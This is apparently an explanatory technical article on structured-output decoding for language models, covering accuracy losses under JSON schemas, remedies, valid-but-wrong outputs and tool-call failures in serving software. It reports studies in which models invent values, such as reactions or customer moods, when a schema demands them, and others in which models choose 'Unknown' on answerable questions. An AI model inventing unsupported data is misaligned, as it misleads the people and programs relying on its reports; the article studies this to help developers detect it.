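The newer closed models lost almost no accuracy from the formatting prompt. GPT-5.4 nano also did well with a JSON mask, but its accuracy dropped sharply with the other grammars. With an XML mask, its maths score fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. On one of these XML prompts, it scored 29.5%, while its predecessor, GPT-5 nano, scored 86.7%. The researchers suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model to work with JSON constraints and that this training didn't carry over to other grammars. A developer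 who changes the format should therefore test accuracy again, even if every reply parses.

### A study that blames the mask

Reddy and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion when they ran the same kind of comparison on MATH-500 with six older open-weight models. Describing the schema in the prompt lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and adding a mask lowered it by a further 9 to 28. Their largest model, Qwen2.5 14B, fell from 76.0% to 70.8% with the schema in the prompt, and to 47.6% with the mask added.

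A difference in scoring may explain much of this. The scores with masking are identical to those in the paper's main results, which count an answer only if it is right and in the required format. By that stricter measure, Qwen2.5 14B scored 47.0% with a format prompt and no mask, almost the same as with a mask. For the other five models, the two methods differed by at most 3.4 points. If the free-text and prompt-only scores in the comparison came from a more lenient measure, the change of measure accounts for most of the loss that the paper attributes to masking. The paper describes the whole comparison as answer accuracy, so this is only a suspicion.

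The evidence that the prompt is the main cause is stronger, at least for tasks that need reasoning and schemas that leave room for it. The two papers also used different models and engines, and a mask will reduce accuracy more for a model that rarely produces the format by itself.

### Long schemas and hard problems

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that the loss depends on how close a model is to its limits. The study didn't test masking of this kind. Its main JSON prompt was 1,774 characters long and asked for a summary of the problem, the known values, an approach, checked steps and a final answer. For comparison, a detailed prose prompt asked for the same content without the JSON. These are the results on 100 of the hardest MATH problems:

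| Model | Short free-text prompt | Detailed prose prompt | Detailed JSON prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

On the much easier GSM8K problems, JSON changed no model's score by more than 4 points.

Haiku lost 36 points in Fan's test, while Lee and colleagues found that the same model lost nothing. Most of the difference comes from the token limit and the length of the schema. Fan first allowed 2,048 tokens per reply, and 49% of Haiku's JSON replies hit that limit. With 8,192 tokens, the limit Lee and colleagues used, Haiku scored 84.0%. With a schema that had just one reasoning field and an answer, it scored 90.3%, slightly above its free-text score.

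Truncation can't explain GPT-4o mini's 28-point loss, because none of its replies reached the token limit. But the model also lost almost nothing with the short schema. Before blaming JSON for a drop in accuracy, a developer should remove unused fields and check whether replies are running out of tokens.

The two studies agree that a format can reduce accuracy even without a mask, that some recent closed models handle simple formats without a loss, and that letting other models reason freely before formatting recovers most of their loss. They differ on how reliably the stronger models avoid a loss. Fan tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from AIME, an American maths competition, and its accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON. This net loss of seven problems could be chance (*p* = 0.09), and a 4-point loss on GPQA wasn't significant either. The combined result is significant, but Fan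 decided to combine the two after seeing the data.

Sonnet's apparent immunity is also less certain than it looks in the table. When Fan repeated the test with the long schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the API and keeps the first result. Fan may be right, but a developer getting the later scores would have had a serious problem whatever the cause.

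The idea of "capacity" is also rather loose. Sonnet and Haiku were almost equally accurate in free text, so the term has to mean something other than ability. Fan reports that on the problems both models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku used 665, and suggests that Sonnet had more room left for the format. This explanation fits the results but doesn't show what happens inside either model. Fan also cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, so format may not affect accuracy on many tasks.

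### Reasoning first, format second

Most remedies let the model do its working before it has to commit to an answer in the required format. These examples show how much that can help:

| Remedy | Model and task | Without it | With it | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning field before the answer | GPT-4o, hard MATH | 17.0% | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Reason, then format, in one reply | Claude Haiku 4.5, hard MATH | 54.3% | 82.0% | 89.0% |
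| Draft, then constrain | Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 15.2% | 39.0% | not reported |
| Trigger token | SmolLM3 3B, GSM8K | 46.7% | 83.0% | 72.8% |

The first two rows come from Fan, the third from Reddy and colleagues and the last from Nguyen and colleagues.

A reasoning field is the cheapest remedy, since the developer pays only for the extra tokens. GPT-4o scored 17.0% when the schema had only an answer field, and adding a reasoning field brought its accuracy back to the free-text level. The field is worth adding whenever an answer takes more than one step. It has to come before the answer, and Anthropic's structured outputs put required fields before optional ones, so with Anthropic the reasoning field must be required.

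Hidden reasoning, which vendors often call thinking, has a similar effect without changing the schema. Lee and colleagues found that it significantly improved accuracy in 43 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points. It didn't help with writing in LaTeX. Hidden reasoning is the natural choice for a hard problem if the model offers it and the user can wait.

Using two passes carries less risk but takes roughly twice as many tokens. The first call asks for an answer in free text without mentioning a format, and the second converts the answer. This significantly improved results in 42 of the 72 comparisons and worsened them in only 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. It also recovered part of the loss in writing quality. The extra tokens are reasonable for a difficult calculation or a report, but wasteful for copying a date out of an email.

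Fan's version puts both stages in one reply, with the reasoning first and the JSON after it. It recovered about 80% of the accuracy Haiku lost and 87% of what GPT-4o mini lost. But the program has to separate the JSON from the reasoning before parsing it.

In **drafting before constraining**, the model first writes a draft without constraints, then writes the final output with the draft in its context while the engine uses a mask to enforce the schema. After a worked solution, the model is much more likely to write the opening bracket and field names without being forced to, so the *Z* values in the earlier formula are closer to 1 and masking causes less distortion.

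The schema that Reddy and colleagues used for GSM8K already had a list of steps before the answer, so the draft did more than give the model room to reason. Larger models gained less, with Qwen2.5 14B going from 86.4% to 95.2%. A smaller model can do the second pass. When a 7B model wrote drafts and a 1.5B model formatted them, the pair scored about 91%, more than the 14B model alone with a mask. Drafting first suits developers who run small models and need every reply to parse, but it helps much less with a strong model that already follows the schema.

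**A trigger token** does the same job in a single call. The model writes freely until it produces a chosen token, and the engine then starts masking. If the trigger is an opening curly bracket, the engine may interrupt the reasoning, because maths often contains curly brackets. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5 9B scored 61.9% on GSM8K when a curly bracket could start the masking. The researchers fixed this by using the end token as the only trigger. When the model produces that token, the engine makes it write the JSON before the reply ends. Qwen3.5 9B then scored 93.4%, compared with 85.7% when the engine constrained the whole reply and 92.1% when a larger model extracted the answer in a second pass.

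This adds only about 5 to 20 tokens, so it's probably the best trade-off for anyone who runs an open-weight model and can change its decoding loop. The final object can still contradict the reasoning. In one example, the reasoning ended with "The final answer is 0", but the JSON gave 30. It's worth logging both the reasoning and the object and checking a sample for disagreements.

### Training a model under the grammar

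All of these methods add some work to every request. A company that sends millions of requests with the same grammar may prefer to train the model once to choose better among valid outputs.

Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, do this with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with a high score more likely. For each input, the model writes three candidates under the mask. A fourth comes from beam search, a method that keeps several partial texts and continues the most probable ones. A frozen copy of the original model then gives each candidate two scores:

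- how probable the candidate is, given the input
- how probable the input is, given the candidate

The second score rewards outputs that keep enough information to reconstruct the input. Without it, training tends to favour bland outputs that leave out information. The method combines the two scores for each candidate, compares the result with the average of the other three, and raises the probability of the better candidates. It needs example inputs but no correct answers.

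One study tested Llama models with 1B, 3B and 8B parameters on three tasks: translating English into a written notation for sign language, sorting scientific abstracts into categories, and listing the names in a text. The trained models were on average 9.8 points more accurate than with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable allowed token at each step. On the sign-language task, the 1B model's score for overlap with reference translations rose from 0.342 to 0.570. The trained models need no extra generation when they run.

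With the 1B model, the researchers also compared training with methods that draw ten samples and correct for the distortion from masking. Correcting the distribution doesn't reliably produce a better answer, even with ten times the computation. One of these methods, importance sampling, beat the trained model at sorting abstracts (0.442 against 0.400), but on the sign-language task it scored 0.302, below the untrained model's 0.339 with greedy decoding.

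The model has to be trained again whenever the grammar changes, and none of the three tasks involved the kind of multi-step reasoning that suffers most from a required format. Training makes sense for a stable, high-volume task on a model that the company runs itself. Beam search is worth trying first. It requires about three times as much generation per request, but when listing names, the untrained 8B model scored 0.857 with beam search, while the trained model scored 0.787 with greedy decoding.

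## Valid output with wrong content, and answers a schema has no room for

A program can reject a reply that doesn't parse and ask for another, but if the reply parses and its content is wrong, the program acts on it. Constrained decoding prevents nearly all parse errors. A reply that would have failed to parse may now give the right answer in a usable form, but it may also give a wrong answer, which the program accepts because there is no parse error to flag it.

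### A 30-minute meeting that became three hours

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, measured how often each of these happens in small models. Three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters answered 1,000 computer-generated questions each, such as how many balls are left in a box after Sam adds some and removes others. Ray compared JSON that only the prompt asked for with a schema that constrained decoding enforced:

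| Method | Right and schema-valid | Wrong but valid | Not schema-valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 12.0% | 49.5% | 38.5% |
| Enforced schema | 11.0% | 88.9% | under 0.1% |

Parse success rose from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of usable right answers fell by one percentage point. In effect, the replies that the parser used to reject had become wrong answers that it accepted.

The models varied widely around this average. With enforcement, the share of usable right answers fell by 6 and 13 points for the two Qwen2.5 models. It rose by about 16 points for SmolLM2 1.7B, whose JSON had often been malformed, because enforcement made many of its right answers usable. However, SmolLM2's share of valid but wrong replies also rose, by 37 points.

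Ray then tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 requests to put a meeting in a calendar. Every reply was schema-valid with either method, but correct calls fell from 91.5% with the prompt alone to 48.0% with the enforced schema. One request was for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. The enforced object had the right date, time, attendee and topic, but a `duration_minutes` of 180. A calendar service would accept this and book three hours, since the schema only required the field to be a whole number of at least 1.

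All 104 failures under enforcement had a wrong duration, and 102 of them had no other error. This pattern suggests a specific fault more than a general loss of understanding. The two methods may also have differed in more than enforcement. The prompt printed in the paper includes the tool's name but none of the six argument names, and a small model could hardly have guessed all six 200 times in a row. So the prompt-only runs presumably had further instructions, and it is unclear from the paper whether the enforced runs had them too.

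The rest of the evidence is also limited. Ray worked alone, used synthetic tasks and tested no model larger than 3 billion parameters. The largest still lost 15 points of answer accuracy on the general questions, so the effect isn't confined to the very smallest models, but nothing here shows that a much larger model would make errors like the three-hour meetings in the calendar test. That test does show that a validity check can't detect this kind of loss, because validity was 100% before and after.

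### Larger models and real documents

Enforcement did much better in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, September 2026), which tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or choosing which functions to call. With enforcement, every model reached 100% validity, and content usually improved too. Llama 3.2 1B's content score rose from 0.771 to 0.986, and the 3B version's rose from 0.777 to 0.991, so the 1B model with enforcement scored well above the 3B model without it.

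Much of the gain came from fixing values that were right but had the wrong type. Two models wrote receipt prices as strings such as `"$4.98"`. When the engine made them write numbers, their score on that task went from zero to full marks.

Enforcement didn't help when a model left out part of the job. One task required a web search and then an email. Qwen3 0.6B wrote only the search, with or without enforcement, and the object was valid because the schema required at least one call. Llama 3.2 1B wrote both calls and got full marks, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

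With only 14 tasks, one failure lowers a model's validity by 7 points, so the exact scores don't mean much. Still, three of the tasks, like Ray's calendar test, involved copying values out of a text, and no model's overall content score fell by more than 0.001 under enforcement. That is some reason to suspect that the duration errors were specific to one model, schema or engine.

For larger models, enforcement seems to change the content very little, and much of the content is wrong anyway. Yin Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, tested four models on 300 restaurant orders and a menu of seven items. For each order, the model had to accept it, ask for clarification or reject it for safety. Li counted an acceptance as unsafe if the order broke a stated allergy or diet, or included something that wasn't on the menu. The first figure in each cell is for the prompt alone and the second is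 for an enforced schema:

| Model | Schema-valid | Exactly right | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% / 100% | 83.0% / 81.3% | 0.3% / 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100% / 100% | 31.3% / 30.7% | 15.0% / 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.7% / 100% | 31.7% / 36.0% | 13.3% / 8.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.7% / 100% | 0% / 2.0% | 45.0% / 41.7% |

"Exactly right" is a harsh standard, since leaving out a default size counts as a failure. GPT-OSS made the right decision to accept, ask or reject in 98.7% of the enforced cases, so most of its failures were in the details. Gemma did about as well as a program that accepts every order. Six of the ten kinds of order were acceptable, so such a program would make the right decision 60% of the time and an unsafe one at least 40% of the time. Gemma's rates were 61% and 41.7%.

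A stricter schema could prevent some of these mistakes. When a customer asked for a burger with pineapple, Qwen3 accepted pineapple as an extra, although the restaurant doesn't offer it. A schema that listed the permitted extras would have blocked it. But when a customer with a peanut allergy asked for satay noodles, Gemma accepted the order, and the output was valid because the noodles are on the menu. Li recommends checking every order against the menu and the safety rules after the schema check, and asking the customer about any failure instead of repairing the order automatically.

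*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) covers more models and more realistic sources. It tested 21 models on 5,000 questions about encyclopedia text, 209 documents and 115 meetings. The models received transcripts of the documents and meetings, so poor vision or hearing can't explain their errors. The best model for each source got 83.0% of the values right on text, 67.2% on documents and 23.7% on meetings. On text, 99.97% of GPT-5.4's replies matched the schema, but only 48.6% were right in every field.

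Part of that gap arises because one wrong value makes the whole object wrong. GPT-5.4 got 82.5% of individual values right, and if errors were independent, an object with four such values would be entirely right only 46% of the time. The scoring is also strict. "United States" counts as wrong if the expected value is "American", and so does a list with the right items in a different order. With partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4 scored 88.7%.

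Other errors are real and very hard to notice from the record alone. In one meeting, the participants gave a product's target market as people aged 15 to 35, and a model wrote "25 to 35". Adding schema enforcement for three models on the meetings changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested models on whole PDFs, including company reports and loan agreements. When the models produced valid JSON, 72.9% of the fields were right. On sports results, 90% of replies were valid but only 12.5% of fields passed, partly because a whole list of athletes could fail as a single field. On the loan agreements, enforcing the schema lowered GPT-5's score from 86.9% to 70.0% but raised Gemini 3 Pro's from 84.6% to 88.5%. In *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests models on images, Gemini 2.5 Pro met the schema nearly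 98% of the time, but no model got more than 20% of whole objects right, even with lenient matching.

OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which probably make fewer mistakes than these. The parse rate doesn't show how many mistakes a model makes, so a developer has to compare accepted records with their sources. Checking 200 random records takes an afternoon, and if none contains an error, the true error rate is probably below 1.5%, which is good enough for many purposes. Ray suggests reporting the rate of wrong but valid output alongside validity, and that rate is the more useful of the two for a program that acts on what it receives.

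### When the source doesn't contain the answer

Sometimes a model writes a wrong value because the input doesn't contain the right one. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026) gives the example of a maintenance report on an overheated motor that doesn't identify the cause. The model should enter the root cause as unknown rather than assume that the cooling system failed.

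Suppose the schema requires a root cause and permits only "cooling failure", "bearing wear" and "overload". The engine then blocks "unknown" and renormalises the probabilities of the permitted answers. If the model gives "unknown" a probability of 97%, "cooling failure" 2% and the other two causes 1% between them, the program receives "cooling failure" two times out of three, and nothing in the output shows that its original probability was only 2%.

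Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured how often models invent values in this situation. In the main test, 13 models received a social media post with its number of likes and replies, but not the text of any reply, and had to describe how people had reacted. Usman asked for the answer in three forms: prose, JSON in which every field could be null or "insufficient evidence", and JSON in which every field needed a real value. These are the percentages of replies with an invented reaction for six of the models:

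| Model | Prose | JSON with a way out | JSON, real values required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The schema's effect is clearest in GPT-5.5. Its prose answers almost always acknowledged that it had no evidence, and when the schema included a way to leave the question unanswered, it always used it. When every field required a real value, it invented a reaction in all 40 trials.

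The results for the open-weight models are weaker evidence against schemas because eight of the nine invented a reaction in at least 82% of their prose answers, so a schema couldn't have made them much less honest. The strictest form had no honest valid answer, so a model could only invent something or break the format. Haiku broke it every time and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields, while Opus did so in 39 of 53 trials. These honest answers would have caused parse errors in a program. Usman requested JSON from these models but didn't enforce it, and an engine that enforced it would have blocked the prose.

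A second test used support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. The schema had a fixed list of values for the customer's mood, and GPT-5.5 invented a mood in all 20 tickets. In one, it chose "frustrated" because the ticket was high priority and the customer had called three times before. The program stores that guess, even if it is reasonable, exactly as it would store a mood taken from a transcript. But GPT-5.5 never invented a quotation from the customer, because that field was a string and it could write "no quote available". So the risk is highest in required fields with a fixed list.

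Telling a model in the prompt not to guess is a poor substitute for a schema that lets it decline to answer. In an earlier version of the task, telling models not to infer people's feelings cut invented reactions from 39% to 4% when they answered in prose. When they had to fill in required fields, the same instruction made no difference for four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5, though each had only ten trials.

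A developer can also create a required field without meaning to. When Anthropic's Java library builds a schema from a class, it requires every field, even those annotated as optional. Anthropic also suggests making optional fields required if they always have a reasonable default, since this keeps the grammar small. That's fine for a setting such as the number of search results, but a default due date on an invoice would also be made up.

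### Models that ignore "unknown", and models that overuse it

Adding "unknown" to the schema solves the problem only if the model uses it properly. In Usman's test, the open-weight models still invented a reaction in 60% to 100% of replies when the schema gave them such an option. Usman then enforced a schema with that option on five of the models, with 40 trials each. None of them used it for the sentiment, the main themes or the sample reaction. In twelve replies, the model used it for the level of controversy but still invented a reaction.

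Janghoon Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested small Qwen3 models that had to choose among ten tools or answer "None". Restricting the output to those eleven answers made the models better at picking a tool when one was suitable. But when no tool was suitable, the rate of correct "None" answers in English was lower than in free text, by 29.5 points for the 0.6B model and 8.8 points for the 4B model. In Korean, the 4B model showed no clear loss. Part of the drop in the smaller models came from cutting answers to one line, not from the list.

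Models also often abstain when a question has an answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" as an option to true-or-false logic questions that all had an answer. Three models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. A meaningless option such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. On questions with four choices, adding "Unknown" made little difference.

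Ling and colleagues conclude that the models were abstaining on questions they could answer. When the researchers removed the "unknown" option and asked those questions again, the models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. They were still wrong about a third of the time. On a quiz, answering with that accuracy is better than leaving a blank, but for a program that approves medical claims, "unknown" may be the better answer even if the researchers count it as an error.

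A developer therefore needs to test the null option on two sets of documents, one where the value is present and one where somebody has removed it. Testing only the second set would give a perfect score to a model that always writes null.

### How a refusal or warning reaches somebody

A person immediately understands "I can't help with that", but a program that expects an invoice needs a separate signal that the model has refused. OpenAI added one when it introduced Structured Outputs in 2024. It is a string called `refusal`, kept separate from the model's ordinary content. In OpenAI's sample response, the refusal has the finish reason `stop`, the same value as a normal completed reply, so a program that checks only the finish reason and not `refusal` will miss it.

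When a model refuses a request, Anthropic's API returns the stop reason `refusal`, but the HTTP status is still 200 (success) and the developer pays for the tokens. A program that looks only for HTTP errors will try to parse the refusal as data, which will usually fail and leave the developer looking for a formatting bug. Anthropic warns that a schema field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning, which some developers add to protect accuracy, can cause a refusal. It recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

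These signals cover refusals for safety reasons but not doubt about the answer. If a scan is blurred and the total might be 1,249.50 or 1,244.50, the model has no safety reason to refuse, so the reply ends normally. The program receives one of the two numbers, and any warning that it may be wrong has to go somewhere else.

Unix programs have a good solution to this. Each one has two separate outputs, standard output for results and standard error for messages about problems. With an invented program, the command looks like this:

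```sh
read-invoice scan.pdf > invoice.json
```

The JSON goes into the file, while a warning about the blurred total still appears in the terminal. The program also returns an exit status, a number that other programs can check to see whether the program succeeded. A model's stop reason serves a similar purpose.

A developer can imitate standard error by giving the model a function for reporting problems or a notes field that the program shows to a person. The labels that separate progress updates from final answers in OpenAI's API can also keep comments out of the data. Like standard error, these methods only help if somebody reads the messages. A scheduled job that runs at night often writes its warnings to a log file that nobody opens until something breaks.

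In Usman's ticket test, Claude Opus 4.8 reported a problem by ignoring the required schema and returning a JSON object with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. The program would still have rejected this, but a developer could read the reason in the log. It would be better to include such a status in the schema from the start.

### One invoice schema, before and after

Suppose an invoice contains the words "Total: 1,249.50. Payment due 30 days after delivery." It gives no currency and no delivery date. A developer might start with this schema:

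```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "total": {"type": "number"},
    "currency": {"type": "string", "enum": ["USD", "EUR", "GBP"]},
    "due": {"type": "string", "format": "date"}
  },
  "required": ["total", "currency", "due"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The only valid replies contain a currency and a date, so the model has to invent both. It might write `"USD"` and `"2027-04-02"`, and the program would schedule the payment. This version gives the model other options:

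```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "due_text": {
      "type": ["string", "null"],
      "description": "Exact words about the due date, or null if there are none"
    },
    "total": {"type": ["number", "null"]},
    "currency": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["USD", "EUR", "GBP", "other", "unknown"]
    },
    "due": {
      "type": ["string", "null"],
      "format": "date",
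      "description": "Null if the invoice does not determine a date"
    },
    "needs_review": {"type": "boolean"},
    "note": {"type": ["string", "null"]}
  },
  "required": ["due_text", "total", "currency", "due", "needs_review", "note"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The model can now write:

```json
{
  "due_text": "Payment due 30 days after delivery",
  "total": 1249.50,
  "currency": "unknown",
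  "due": null,
  "needs_review": true,
  "note": "The invoice gives no currency or delivery date."
}
```

Every field is still required, so the model can't simply forget one. This matters for finding errors later. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish a field that is absent from one that is explicitly null, because the model may have overlooked the absent field, whereas null records that it found no value. Each addition has a cost:

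| Addition | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Null for the total and due date | The model needn't invent a value | All later code has to handle null |
| "Other" and "unknown" currencies | Foreign and missing currencies no longer become dollars | The payment program needs a rule for each |
| `due_text` | The program can search the invoice for the quoted words | More tokens, and a real quotation can accompany a wrong date |
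| `needs_review` | The program knows when to stop | The model may set it wrongly |
| `note` | A person can see what the problem is | More tokens, and no benefit unless somebody reads it |

The four fields that can be null also count towards Anthropic's limit of 16 fields with a choice of types. The currency field doesn't count if its list includes "unknown". The quotation is especially useful with Claude because Anthropic's citation feature doesn't work with JSON outputs.

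Null also doesn't show whether a date is missing, illegible or not applicable. A person can read the reason in the note, but a program can't reliably act on free text. If the difference matters, the developer should add a field with a fixed list of reasons.

The program shouldn't rely on `needs_review` alone, because the model may set it to false and still leave the date null. *Never the Number* (2026) distinguishes statistical abstention, in which a system estimates whether to trust its answer, from structural abstention, in which a request the system can't answer has no valid form. A payment function that accepts only a real date and a known currency uses structural abstention, so it stops this invoice whatever the model wrote in `needs_review`.

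The largest drawback is usually the time people spend on reviews. As an example with invented error rates, suppose 500 of 10,000 invoices have no due date. The first schema produces 500 invented dates. With the second, suppose the model correctly writes null for 98% of the 500 and wrongly writes null for 3% of the other 9,500. That leaves 10 invented dates and sends 775 invoices to a person, 285 of them unnecessarily. At five minutes each, the reviews take about 65 hours, or about eight minutes for every invented date they prevent. Sorting out a payment made on the wrong date can easily take longer than that, but fixing a wrong tag in a photo collection probably doesn't.

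## How a tool call reaches a function, and where it fails

A payment function can stop a bad invoice only if the model's call reaches it intact. Several pieces of software handle the call along the way, and any of them can damage or lose it even if the model wrote it correctly. The developer sees a failed call whether the model or the software caused it, and may blame the model for a fault in the server.

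### One call from start to finish

Suppose a customer asks an assistant when invoice 4071 is due, and the developer has supplied this tool:

```json
{
  "name": "get_invoice",
  "description": "Look up an invoice by its number.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"number": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["number"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The call goes through seven stages, and each has its own typical failure.

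1. The server combines the tool definition and the messages into one sequence of tokens. It follows the model's chat template, which adds special marker tokens to show where each message starts and ends. If the template leaves out a marker or garbles a message, the model reads a different conversation from the one the developer sent.
2. The model starts a tool call by writing a marker that opens a section for calls. It may fail to do this and answer without looking anything up, or it may call a tool when nobody needs one.
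3. The model writes the function's name and the arguments. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, would write `functions.get_invoice:0`, a separating marker and `{"number": "4071"}`. According to *tool call guidance*, a copy of Moonshot's instructions, the first part is an ID that contains the function's name and an index. At this stage the model may invent a function or get the invoice number wrong.
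4. A parser on the server finds the markers and converts the text between them into the API's format. In Moonshot AI's *use kimi api to complete tool calls*, the developer's program receives the finish reason `tool_calls` and a list of calls, each with an ID, a name and a string of JSON arguments. If the parser doesn't recognise what the model wrote, the program may receive raw markers in the answer text, or no call at all.
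5. A validator compares the arguments with the schema. It would reject `{"id": "4071"}`, because the schema has no `id` field and requires `number`. If there is no validator, the function has to deal with the bad arguments itself.
6. The developer's program runs the function. A schema-valid call can still fail here, for example because the invoice doesn't exist or the database is down.
7. The program returns the result with the call's ID, and the server builds a new prompt that includes both. The model may misread the result, perhaps by taking the date of issue for the due date. An ID in the wrong format can also spoil the next call, as happened with Kimi K2.

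### Kimi K2 on two servers

Moonshot tests tool calling with a set of 4,000 requests. A developer describes running them on vLLM, an open-source server for language models, in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. The model was Kimi K2 both there and on Moonshot's own API, but the results were very different:

| Server | Tool calls | Schema errors | Calls that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's API | 1,286 | 0 | 1,286 |
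| vLLM, at first | 248 | 30 | 218 |
| vLLM, after fixes | 1,325 | 318 | 1,007 |

vLLM initially returned 248 calls, and 88% of them passed. Most of the shortfall came from about a thousand missing calls, where the replies ended as ordinary text instead. The developer traced the problems to three causes.

The first was a missing suffix in the prompt. Kimi's template adds markers after the user's message to open the assistant's reply, but only if the server passes a setting named `add_generation_prompt`. Kimi's code accepted that setting only through a catch-all for extra arguments. For security reasons, vLLM passes only the arguments that a template function names explicitly, so it dropped the setting without an error. The prompt ended after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of starting a reply. The developer found this by building the prompt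 separately and sending it to a lower-level part of the API, which made most of the failures disappear. Moonshot then named the setting explicitly in the model's files.

Empty messages caused the next problem. When an assistant calls a tool, its message often has no text, so the conversation history contains an empty string. vLLM converted that string into a list with one empty text item. Kimi's template could handle only a string, so it printed the list into the prompt as `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`, and the model read this as part of an earlier assistant message. Moonshot changed the template to accept both forms.

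The third cause was a strict parser. Kimi's format requires IDs such as `functions.search:2`, but the model sometimes wrote `search:2`. vLLM's parser looked for the function's name after the first full stop, so when there was none, it raised an error and discarded the whole call, even if the arguments were correct. The Kimi team explained that the model can imitate IDs such as `search:0` that another system left in the history. Moonshot's API avoids this by rewriting all old IDs before the model reads them, and the company recommends that other servers do the same. The developer also proposed a more tolerant parser for vLLM, which is one of the safer repairs because the parser can check that `search` exactly matches the name of a tool in the request.

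vLLM's treatment of extra arguments was a deliberate security measure, and its conversion of strings to lists was meant to standardise messages. Neither would have caused trouble with a template written for it. Testing the model and the server separately could easily have missed both faults, so a developer should look at the finished prompt, or better still the token IDs, before blaming the model.

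### Calls to tools that weren't there

After the fixes, 76% of the calls passed. vLLM also reports an "overall success rate" of 99.925%, but that is only the share of requests that completed (3,997 of 4,000).

To find out whether a server calls tools at the right times, Moonshot compares its replies with those from the official API. Precision is the share of the server's tool calls that the official API also made, and recall is the share of the official API's calls that the server made. The score combines them:

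F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On vLLM, precision was 81.96% and recall 85.24%, for an F1 score of 83.57%. Because the model's choices are partly random, repeated runs on Moonshot's official API averaged an F1 score of only 84%, with a low of 82.71%, according to Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*. The repaired vLLM server's decisions about when to call a tool therefore matched the official API's roughly as well as the API's own runs matched each other, and the remaining gap was in the calls themselves.

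The developer found that the model sometimes called tools the current request didn't include. For example, it might call `img_gen`, an image generator that appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available. Moonshot's API prevents this with an "Enforcer", which uses constrained decoding to block the name of any tool not in the request. vLLM had no such feature at the time. The vLLM project doesn't report how many of the 318 failures were calls to missing tools.

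The Enforcer guarantees a permitted name but not a sensible choice, so Moonshot's zero schema errors don't show that all 1,286 calls were useful.

Other companies that hosted Kimi K2 had similar trouble. In Moonshot AI's results from 15 November 2025, four outside providers had no schema errors and called tools at about the right times, but six others, including vLLM and another open-source server, SGLang, had schema accuracy between 72% and 76%. Such similar scores suggest a shared cause, probably missing enforcement. Groq, a hosting company, had perfect schema accuracy but an F1 score of only 69.52%, well below the 80% that Moonshot considers acceptable, so a developer who checked only for schema errors would have missed the problem.

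Moonshot AI later released a broader set of tests with Kimi K2.6. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many reports of odd benchmark scores to wrong decoding settings, such as temperature. The new tests check those settings first, then image input, long answers and tool calls. A full run took about 15 hours on 16 GPUs, which is reasonable for a hosting company but too much for most of its customers.

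### Server errors and model errors

NVIDIA looked for the same kinds of fault in Dynamo, its own software for serving models. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) reports between 36 and 48 test requests for each of seven models, on the released version and on a newer development version. These are the numbers of failures:

| Model | Release: server | Release: other | Newer version: server | Newer version: other |
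|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 21 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2 | 12 | 2 | 12 |

The "server" category covers parser faults and timeouts, while "other" covers mistakes by the model and cases that need inspection. In the release, 32 of the 51 failures were in the server category. This split is fairly credible because NVIDIA had little reason to exaggerate faults in its own product, but the tests are few and most scenarios are counted twice, once with streaming and once without.

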